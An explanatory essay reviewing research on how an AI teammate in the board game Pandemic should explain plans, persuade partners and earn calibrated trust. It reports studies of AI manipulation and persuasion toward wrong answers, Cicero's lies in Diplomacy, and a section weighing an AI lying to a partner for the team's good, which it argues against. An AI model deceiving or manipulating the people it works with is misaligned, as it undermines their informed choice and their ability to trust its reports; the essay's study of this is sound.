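Every short explanation leaves facts out, so an omission isn't wrong in itself. A reasonable test is whether the missing fact might change the partner's decision, as the risk of an outbreak might. If a move has a two-in-three chance of being safe, "probably fine" is true, but many people would take it to mean something safer. Giving the actual number removes most of the slant.

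Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight kinds of pressure or manipulation in an AI's messages, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. False urgency is hard to identify in Pandemic because the game has many real deadlines. After seven outbreaks, for example, a warning that one more will lose the game is correct. A filter based only on wording would remove good advice, so the program would have to check each warning against the board.

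The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards with one-sided arguments. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative cues, and in the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

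On policy questions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, but the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour. On the other topics, the instructions to manipulate sometimes made the model more persuasive. More people became surer of their investment choice, and more switched to the other supplement. Pressure can therefore work, but an AI that avoids it doesn't necessarily lose much influence. These participants also could do little to check what the model told them, whereas the Researcher can count the cubes on Madrid herself.

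### When to count on the partner

The AI's choice of plan should depend on how likely its partner is to play her part. In the earlier example, on its turn just before the Researcher's, the AI can stay in Atlanta and wait for her card or set off for Madrid, where it needs nothing from her. Suppose, with invented figures, that the team wins 50% of the time if the AI waits and she brings the card. If the AI waits and she goes elsewhere, it has wasted its turn and the team wins 30% of the time. If the AI goes to Madrid, the team wins 42% of the time.

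If p is the probability that she complies, waiting wins with probability

0.50p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.20p

This is more than 0.42 only if p is above 0.60, so the AI should count on the handover only if it thinks she is more than 60% likely to come. Otherwise, it should choose the plan that needs no help.

For the general rule, let C be the chance of winning if the partner complies, R the chance if she refuses, and S the chance with the plan that doesn't need her. When S lies between R and C, the AI should count on her if

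p > (S − R) / (C − R)

The numerator is what the team loses if the AI relies on her and she refuses, and the denominator is the difference her compliance makes. If the team loses little when a plan fails, the threshold is low, so the AI can propose the plan even to a doubtful partner.

The same figures put a value on an explanation:

| Chance she complies, before and after the explanation | Best chance of winning before | Best chance after | Gain |
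|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 42% | 42% | none |
| 50% to 80% | 42% | 46% | 4 points |
| 70% to 90% | 44% | 48% | 4 points |

In the first row, the explanation makes her more willing but leaves her below the threshold, so the AI still goes to Madrid and the team gains nothing from the explanation this turn. Above the threshold, every ten-point increase in compliance raises the team's chances by two points.

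The AI may do even better by asking her whether she will follow the plan before it commits to one. If she answers honestly and keeps her word, the team gets the 50% plan when she agrees and the 42% plan when she doesn't. With p at 60%, that averages 46.8%, nearly five points more than the AI could get without asking. The benefit is largest at the threshold, where the AI has the least reason to prefer one plan over the other.

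The threshold is a rough guide, because small errors in the estimated win rates change it a lot. If the plan without help really wins 44% of the time, the threshold rises to 70%, and if it wins 40%, the threshold falls to 50%. Estimates from a few hundred simulated games can easily be wrong by that much. The AI also has to estimate p, and searches found no study measuring how often people carry out an AI's proposals in Pandemic.

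Like the scoring of hints in Hanabi, the formula also gives a successful lie the same credit as an honest explanation.

### How persuasive Cicero was

Diplomacy offers better data on how often people do what an AI suggests. The players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret, and reveal them all at once, so they can break their promises. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the game and negotiates in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

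Cicero first chooses a set of moves, and its language model then writes messages to fit them. If Cicero is playing France and plans to send a fleet to Portugal, the model writes messages to France's neighbours that fit that move. A Pandemic program could work the same way, with the planner choosing which card one player should give another and the language model asking for it.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much talking contributed to Cicero's success. They first had copies of Cicero play 180 games with each other, in which only some copies could communicate. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and this difference could have been due to chance. Playing France instead of a middling country added 2.8 centres.

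The researchers then ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the moves they were planning. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful persuasion if the recipient had not planned the suggested move but then made it. This is a good measure for Pandemic too, because it excludes cases where the AI suggests sending the Researcher to Atlanta and her player already planned to do so.

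Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people, compared with 21.1% when people tried to persuade each other. Players also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet Cicero seems to have broken its commitments less often. The researchers' software found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, so these rates are approximate.

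The human players lied mostly to Cicero, which received 273 of the 318 messages they admitted were lies. They were also poor judges of each other's honesty, and correctly identified only five lies from other people.

Cicero's low success rate may be due as much to what players thought of it as to what it wrote. They knew that programs were playing and became good at identifying them, so they could discount a sensible proposal because it came from a program. Cicero could also make a promise and then change its moves without telling anyone. The researchers count this as a broken commitment even if the promise was sincere, because the other player may already have acted on it.

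Diplomacy players have good reason to be suspicious of a rival's advice, since it may be a trap. In Pandemic, the AI can't win at the Researcher's expense, so she has much less reason to doubt its motives, though she still has to judge whether its advice is good.

### Advice from PHOLUS

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser called PHOLUS. It followed the game from one player's position and suggested moves or messages to that player, who decided what to do with them. Across twelve games with 41 players, the software randomly gave each player advice on moves, messages, both or neither on each turn.

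| Players | Accepted move advice | Accepted message advice |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

These rates probably understate the adviser's influence. PHOLUS produced new advice whenever the player sent a message, so nobody could have accepted all of it. Players also took single moves from a suggested set or reworded a suggested message.

Players gained the most supply centres on turns when they had both kinds of advice, and did slightly worse on turns when they had only advice on messages. With both kinds, novices who barely knew the rules could compete with experienced players. In five games where novices had this help, one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Twelve games are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that people can benefit from advice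 they mostly don't follow.

Players sometimes had good reason to reject PHOLUS's advice, such as when it recommended attacking a country they wanted as an ally. In one game, Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. PHOLUS suggested excuses to send to Russia. The player ignored them, asked Turkey for support instead, and kept the city. PHOLUS did not know about this plan, and persuading the player to follow its advice would have led to a worse result.

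A Pandemic AI would advise a teammate while also playing, so a refusal can waste the AI's own turn, which never happened to PHOLUS. It therefore has more reason to find out what its partner is planning before it makes a proposal. To find out whether the advice is useful, a designer should measure how often the team wins with and without it, not only how often people follow it.

### Trials of persuasion by language models

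Cicero's results are a poor guide to what current models can do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared recent models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political questions, the models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity, those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

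Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the change in opinion.

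Inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A Pandemic AI doesn't need a lasting effect, because the Researcher can give up her card in one turn.

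An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), directly tested whether persuasive models are less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. But with that instruction, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For open models, the researchers also had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies, which raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2.

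The falsehoods were probably a by-product of packing in more claims, as the models apparently ran short of true things to write. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Training a Pandemic AI to win agreement is likely to make it less accurate too, even if the designer never rewards false claims.

In Pandemic, unlike in political argument, a program can check most of its sentences against the state of the game before sending them. It can delete any claim that doesn't match the number of blue cards it holds, the rules that apply or the positions of the cubes. It should also limit itself to the two or three facts that matter, since a partner who gives in to thirty claims hasn't necessarily been convinced by any of them. The Researcher can check the cards and cubes too, but not the result of 400 simulated games. She has to rely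 on the program for that figure, and checking it against the state of the game wouldn't reveal a mistake in the simulation.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment that is closer to a cooperative board game, because its questions had correct answers and participants earned money for finding them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people a ten-question quiz. Most had a partner who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either a person who earned bonuses for successful persuasion or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

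| Partner's aim | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still did worse with a deceptive partner than alone.

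Claude's influence declined by about one percentage point with each question, while the human persuaders' influence held steady. Liu and colleagues found that the decline was steeper after Claude had argued for a wrong answer and the participant had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. Participants followed Claude 60.5% of the time after such an experience, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

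Those participants could use their own knowledge to catch a bad partner, but people who know less need to be told the answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model. In the first four, the model argued for either the right answers or the wrong ones. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time on the last question, and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the model's record made no reliable difference.

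A Pandemic player is somewhere in between. She finds out whether Madrid had an outbreak, but one outbreak doesn't show that the AI gave her bad odds. By the time she has enough experience to judge its estimates, she may have followed many of them. But the persuaders in these experiments argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. An AI that shares its partner's goal should have no reason to argue for a plan it considers worse.

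All of these trials paired one persuader with one listener. Searches found no study of an AI advising a group that then decides together, such as three humans in a four-player game. The group could be harder to mislead, since only one player has to notice that the AI has miscounted its cards, or easier, if the others go along with the first player to agree. An AI that addresses the whole table gives everyone a chance to object. Telling each player privately that the others have agreed uses pressure to conform, which Akbulut and colleagues count as a manipulative cue.

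### Misleading a partner for the team's good

If the AI is confident that Atlanta is the better plan, and the Researcher wants to win as much as it does, a small lie might seem to help them both. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that a cooperative agent that knows more than its partner could arrive at such lies just by maximising the team's results, even without malice or a badly specified goal.

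Lying would not need a new method. In model reconciliation, every correction to the partner's picture of the task has to be true. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati drop that condition. In their example, a robot takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the building in two places. An honest explanation has to mention both, but the robot could justify the same route with one false statement, either that a door on the direct route doesn't exist or that rubble blocks it. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), they note that an agent might prefer the lie because it is shorter, even if it could have sent the truth.

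Without the condition, the plan no longer has to be the best one in the agent's own model. The program only has to find and describe some model of the world in which the plan looks best, so it could defend a bad plan as easily as a good one.

In Pandemic, an AI player would have the most to gain from lying to a partner who knows every rule but gives more weight to avoiding an outbreak than the AI does, since an honest explanation may not persuade her. Falsely telling her that the Madrid card is at the bottom of the deck could change her mind at once. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a similar case at home, where an assistant that knows its user well tells him white lies to get him to eat healthily.

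In the 2018 paper, Chakraborti and Kambhampati surveyed 147 people on how they felt about deception between teammates. Participants imagined a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a member falsely reported that an area was clear so that the other would search elsewhere. In another, a member gave a false but shorter explanation of a route. In a third, a member blocked the other's path to get a door opened. Some participants judged a human deceiving a human, some a robot deceiving a human, and some a human deceiving a robot.

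Survey participants were split over deception, with few in the middle, and it hardly mattered whether a person or a robot was deceiving the human. White lies in explanations had more support than false reports about the building. That support disappeared when participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, unless the teammate was a robot. The survey can't show how people would react to an actual lie. Participants also read that the deception helped the team or explained the plan more effectively, which a partner in a real game could not know.

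One objection is that a partner who discovers a lie will trust the AI less afterwards. People work with the same AI repeatedly, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati themselves say that the case for deceiving them looks much weaker once later occasions are counted. In the invented Atlanta example, suppose an honest explanation would bring the Researcher to Atlanta 80% of the time and a lie would bring her every time. The lie raises the team's chance of winning from 46% to 50%. If she finds out and her compliance later falls by 12 points, as quiz-takers' compliance did when they caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer, the team's chance in the next such position is 43.6% instead of 46%. Over two such positions, the team would lose more than it gained from the lie. She would have a good chance of finding out, because a Madrid card that is supposedly at the bottom of the deck may turn up that same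 turn.

An AI that lies to persuade a partner also assumes that its plan is right. Suppose the handover's 50% win rate is an average. Three-quarters of the AI's handover plans are sound and win 58% of the time, while the rest depend on some mistake and win 26%. If the Researcher always obeys, the team wins 50% of the time. If she hears the real reasons, spots every mistake, and refuses in time for the team to use the 42% plan instead, the team wins 54%. Even if she spots only half of the mistakes and wrongly refuses one sound plan in ten, it wins just under 51%. Her ability to refuse therefore helps the team, and a lie removes it when the plan is mistaken. The published Pandemic planners lose most of their games, so such mistakes are probably not rare.

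The last objection would hold even if the AI were always right. The rules leave the decision to the player whose turn it is, and she can't really make it if the AI has given her false information about it. Bratman's account of shared activity excludes deception for a similar reason. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the problem with medicine, where doctors once had wide freedom to keep bad news from their patients and have gradually lost it. In a 2004 case they cite, a court held a surgeon at fault for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring proof that the patient would have refused the operation. The Researcher faces a much higher risk, one in three, though only of losing a game.

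They also suggest that people might agree in advance to some deception for the greater good. This would partly answer the complaint about choice, since nobody objects to bluffing in a game where everyone has accepted it. But a player who has agreed to occasional lies has to wonder whether each reassurance is true, and an AI whose partners doubt what it says would find it harder to get a good plan accepted.

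In their rescue scenarios, the team had reason to be brief because communication was limited and lives might depend on speed. A Pandemic player can take another minute to hear the odds. If she still prefers Madrid, the AI can plan its own turn around her choice.

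## Trust, over-reliance and who makes the decisions

A human partner can agree to an AI's plans too readily. Sfikas and Liapis's planner won only about one in five four-player games on random easy deals, so a partner who followed all its proposals would also carry out its mistakes. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the quality of the agent's advice, is a better aim than obedience.

A win rate doesn't measure how good a single proposal is, because some deals may be unwinnable and even a weak planner may play better than a beginner. It is more useful to compare the AI's proposal with what its partner would have done otherwise. A partner over-relies on the AI by following a plan worse than their own, and under-relies on it by rejecting a better one.

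Suppose the AI makes 20 proposals, of which 12 are better than its partner's own plans and 8 are worse. Three partners might respond as follows:

| Partner | Good proposals followed | Bad proposals followed | Compliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 60% |
| Follows three-quarters of each kind | 9 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 55% |
| Spots half of the bad proposals | 11 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 75% | 75% |

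The second and third partners comply equally often, but the third makes many more correct decisions. A designer who looked only at compliance would prefer the first partner.

### Measuring trust in a game

Reported trust is what a player says about the AI, usually in a questionnaire. Compliance is whether she follows its proposals, which the game can log. Correct reliance means following the good proposals and rejecting the bad ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, measured people's trust separately from their use of the AI's predictions, because people can rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as avoiding responsibility for a decision. A Pandemic player might likewise follow the AI's proposal to go to Atlanta so that nobody can blame her if the team loses.

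To measure compliance properly, the game should ask for the player's plan before the AI speaks, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did in Diplomacy.

Correct reliance is harder to measure because researchers have to decide which proposals were good, and the planner can't fairly be used to grade its own. They could use a stronger planner to compare each proposal with the player's own plan over several thousand simulated games, leaving out near-ties. They could also plant mistakes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study that put false information into a chatbot's answers and checked how much it influenced people's finished work. In a Pandemic experiment, the AI could occasionally miscount its blue cards, and researchers could record which players notice.

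In that study, people who relied on the chatbot too much kept going back to its answers. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking an answer. A digital board game could record similar signs, such as whether a player looks at the AI's cards before agreeing to bring it another card.

Questionnaires alone can mislead a designer. Hanabi players strongly preferred a rule-based partner even though they scored no better with it. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), people connected the cables in a simulated computer network while an AI teammate configured the devices. To the researchers' surprise, people rated the AI as more trustworthy and more competent when it explained less.

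*The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024) tested 40 people in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The agent explained to half of them how much it trusted them and how this affected its decisions, and described only its behaviour to the other half. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or team performance. However, people who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the agent more, so a high trust rating may partly reflect how pleasant the explanations were to read.

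### Explaining a refusal

Sometimes the AI won't follow a human partner's plan. The Researcher might ask it to go to Madrid, and it might stay in Atlanta because it expects to cure blue there. *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 156 participants. When an AI teammate explained why it had disobeyed a human's order, people trusted it more, but they trusted it less when it explained why it had lied.

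A Pandemic AI should therefore give its reason when it turns down a request, but it can't count on an explanation to repair the damage if its partner catches it lying. Participants' reactions also depended on personal characteristics, including their ethical views. The experiment measured how participants perceived the teammate, not whether they became better at judging when to follow it.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

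A good explanation should help human partners spot a bad plan. If the AI asks for a blue card and explains that it already has three, but the Researcher can see only two, she can correct it. Experiments on other tasks suggest that people often fail to make such corrections.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that most earlier studies had used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow the AI would improve their results. The researchers instead chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In the experiments, 1,626 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

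On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and highlighting the words behind the answer didn't improve on that (88%). On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews didn't show this pattern, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

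Bansal and colleagues also showed people the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain AI less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI helped only if they then found the right answer themselves. A player who distrusts the Atlanta plan likewise has to come up with a better one.

Two experiments report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75% of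 the time.

| Study | What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
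| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |

In both studies, a one-sided explanation made people more willing to follow right advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. Giving arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. Palod and colleagues write that only this format improved on the plain answer in both respects, but their figures show that the summary did too, though by less. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

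The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, giving arguments for and against would lead to more right decisions than a one-sided argument when the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. Above that, the one-sided argument would do better because people follow it more. A designer therefore needs to know how good the planner is before choosing how it should argue, and one-sided arguments are a poor choice for a planner that loses most of its games.

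People's ratings would have supported the opposite conclusion, because participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the AI's answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for arguments on both sides.

The result also varied with what people knew. Among those who thought they might solve a problem given more time, the share of correct judgements rose from 47.4% with the answer alone to 64.0% with both sides. Among those who already knew the answer, it fell from 80.0% to 61.5%. Both groups were small, but people in the first were like a Pandemic player who could work out the position given a few minutes.

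The used-car study also shows under-reliance. Mishra and colleagues found that people rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. No group averaged more than 66.9% correct decisions, although always following the AI would have resulted in 75%. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar mixture of under-reliance and over-reliance. When people first chose a wrong answer and the AI suggested the right one, they kept their own about half the time, yet they followed the AI in about a third of the cases where it was wrong.

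Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. They chose the cars so that the overall advice was no more likely to be right when the two assessments agreed. People still followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, and those who saw both assessments rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9%). A Pandemic AI could mislead its partner in the same way by announcing that two of its scores favour Atlanta, unless someone has checked that plans on which the scores agree turn out better.

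An AI could also consider whether it or its partner is more likely to be right about a particular decision. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes three designs that estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, and then encouraged people to rely on the stronger one. People over-trusted the AI less with these designs. In Pandemic, the AI might defer more readily to an experienced partner, but it would first need to see enough of her decisions to estimate how good she is.

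### Predictions with and without reasons

An experiment with Ticket to Ride, a competitive board game about claiming railway routes, tested an assistant that predicted an opponent's plans. Thirty players each played three rounds against an opponent whose eye movements the researchers tracked. In one round, the assistant sent a prediction every two minutes and described the moves and glances it was based on. In another, it sent a shorter prediction every minute without the reasoning. In the third, players got no predictions but could see a live map of where the opponent was looking.

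Players' ratings of the three kinds of help did not differ significantly. Their eyes rested on one spot for longer when the predictions came with reasons, possibly because they had more to take in. In interviews, they generally preferred the shorter messages. Some were annoyed that the assistant kept reporting plans that didn't affect their own, and others wanted it to tell them when an earlier prediction no longer held.

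The study did not test whether the reasons helped players spot a wrong prediction. The two versions also sent messages at different rates, so players may have preferred the short messages partly because they came more often. And a player can ignore a forecast about an opponent with little consequence, unlike a teammate's request.

### When a good plan meets bad luck

Suppose the Researcher goes to Atlanta, knowing that Madrid has a one-in-three chance of an outbreak, and the outbreak happens. She may lose faith in a sound plan because people tend to judge a decision by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) draws on research into this bias to study how people adjust their trust in automation from moment to moment.

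*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports how trust changed when people made predictions with an AI's help and then learned the results. Trust generally rose over time as they saw that the AI was accurate. But when they had relied on it and it did worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less on the next task, and their own predictions became worse. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the AI's prediction errors differ from an unlucky card draw. Still, a Pandemic player who has just followed the AI's plan and seen an outbreak in Madrid could easily reject its next good proposal.

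Some loss of trust is reasonable, because an outbreak is more likely if the AI underestimated the risk. Suppose she is 80% sure that the AI's figure of one in three is right, and thinks that if it is wrong, the real risk is two in three. An outbreak is twice as likely if the AI is wrong, so after seeing one she should be about 67% sure that the figure is right. If Madrid survives, she should be about 89% sure, so one draw should change her mind only a little either way.

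Ten forecasts of this kind give much stronger evidence. If three outbreaks occur, she should be more than 98% sure that the AI's odds are right, and if seven occur, only 20% sure. She can make this check only if the AI gives its odds before the cards come up. A single game may contain few such forecasts, so the program should keep a record across games and show how often its one-in-three risks have come true.

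Such a record would also help when a reckless plan succeeds by luck. The success may raise a partner's trust when the plan should have lowered it, and the recorded odds give her a reason to be cautious about repeating the plan.

The evidence for giving players the odds is indirect. Bansal and colleagues found that people did well when they saw the AI's confidence beside its answer, and other researchers have studied how likelihood information affects trust and compliance in human-machine teams. But none of the experiments described here gave players the odds of a joint plan, had the plan fail because of an unlucky draw, and then measured whether players judged the next plan more fairly.

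### The dominant player

Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee an enjoyable game. If the AI's plans are nearly always better than its human partner's, she is right to follow them nearly always, but then she only moves her pawn where the AI tells her. Players already know this problem from human teams, where they call the person who directs everyone's moves the alpha player and the habit quarterbacking.

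In *Cooperative board games* (2017), a post on Freethought Blogs, a blogger writes that the most experienced player often ends up telling everybody else what to do, which is hard to resist because it tends to work. The others then sit around while one person plays. The blogger refuses to play Pandemic because it has this problem so badly.

In 2006, José Zagal, Jochen Rick and Idris Hsi drew design lessons from cooperative board games and warned that such a game can degenerate into one player making the decisions for the team. They recommended giving players different abilities and letting each act without the others' consent. Matt Leacock's rules for Pandemic do both, but they also encourage players to advise each other freely, and an unsure player can still let a confident one decide for her.

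Sfikas and Liapis's single controller plans moves for every pawn, so an AI partner that announced its whole plan each turn would be an alpha player. It could be worse than a human alpha player in some ways, because it would never tire of giving advice and could answer every objection immediately. The chat agent that Chen and colleagues built for Gnomes at Night already sent about twice as many messages as its human partner.

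On the other hand, people may find it easier to ignore a program than a friend. Diplomacy players turned down most of the suggestions PHOLUS gave them, although they were playing for themselves and had no teammate waiting for them. A designer can also make a program hold back advice, which is harder to get an enthusiastic friend to do.

Win rates and trust ratings would not reveal the problem, so a study would also have to record how often each player carried out a plan she had proposed or changed, and ask her how much the decisions felt like her own.

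### Leaving the human something to decide

The simplest remedy is for the AI to offer alternatives. It could tell the Researcher that going to Atlanta would bring an earlier cure and going to Madrid would avoid the most likely outbreak, then let her choose. The experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues give this some support, since people were less inclined to accept an AI's wrong or uncertain answers when they saw more than one side. Neither tested whether people felt more in charge. The AI would still choose which plans to offer, and if it adds that one wins 45% of the time and the other 41%, most players will treat the higher figure as an instruction.

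The AI could also wait until someone asks for advice. A player then has to think about the position first, which should make her less dependent on the advice. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which making advice harder to accept reduced over-reliance but required more effort. But a beginner who is about to discard a vital card may not know she needs help.

An AI could avoid that by interrupting only when the stakes are high. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built an AI coach that does this for a team of two. It watches the players, infers what each is trying to do, and estimates how well the team will do if they carry on. It speaks only if

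g* − g > c + δ

Here g is the score the AI expects from the players' current intentions, g* is the score it expects if both aim for the best plan, c is the penalty for interrupting, and δ is an extra margin that keeps it from interrupting for small gains. In Pandemic, the scores could be chances of winning. If the Researcher's plan would win 41% of the time and the AI's 45%, and c and δ total five percentage points, the AI would say nothing.

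Seo and colleagues tested the coach with 60 people, each of whom worked with a robot teammate on two simulated tasks. Half had the coach. This group averaged 90.8 points in a task about moving heavy boxes, compared with 78.6 for those without it (p < 0.001). In a flood rescue, they saved an average of 6.1 victims, compared with 5.3 (p < 0.01). The coach spoke an average of only 3.9 times in the first task and 2.3 times in the second. Participants mostly rated it favourably, though one complained that a suggestion came too late to be useful.

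This is good evidence that an AI can help a team while speaking rarely. But the teammates could not talk to each other and could see only part of the map, so the coach had information they lacked, whereas in Pandemic everyone can see the board. Seo and colleagues measured compliance by asking people whether they had generally followed the coach, and left calibrating trust to later work.

Waiting and interrupting only rarely don't quite suit a joint plan, because the AI sometimes needs its partner's help to make its own move worthwhile. It can still describe what it needs and let her work out how to provide it. For example, it could tell the Researcher "I need one more blue card to cure blue" instead of giving her every step, as in "Move to Atlanta, give me your card, then go to New York". She then has a problem to solve, and she may find the plan in which the AI comes to Washington.

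Game designers can also change what players know. *The Crew* (2021) analyses a cooperative card game for two to five players in which nobody sees the others' cards and the rules limit communication. One person can't easily direct the whole team in this game or in Hanabi, because nobody has all the information. A digital Pandemic could hide the human players' cards from the AI, so that it would have to ask about them and the players could choose what to reveal. This would work only if the program had no access to the cards. Hiding the cards would also weaken the AI's plans, and players who dislike being directed might not want to answer its questions either.

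Limits on talk are easier to add. The AI could send only one message per turn, or mention another player's move only when that player's card or position affects its own move. Two findings suggest that people would accept such limits: the Ticket to Ride players liked short messages, and Hauptman and colleagues found that people trusted an AI more when it explained less. But a strict limit could remove the information a partner needs to judge a plan. If the AI has room for only one sentence about Atlanta, it should state the risk to Madrid, because a partner given a bare instruction can only obey or refuse.

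The right amount of direction also depends on the player. A beginner may want to hear a full plan for her first few turns, while someone who knows the game may want only a warning before a serious mistake. The game could let each player choose how much direction she gets and change that setting during play. With several people at the table, the AI could also ask the quietest player what she has in mind before offering its own plan, so that she has a say before the AI or a confident teammate decides what the team will do.
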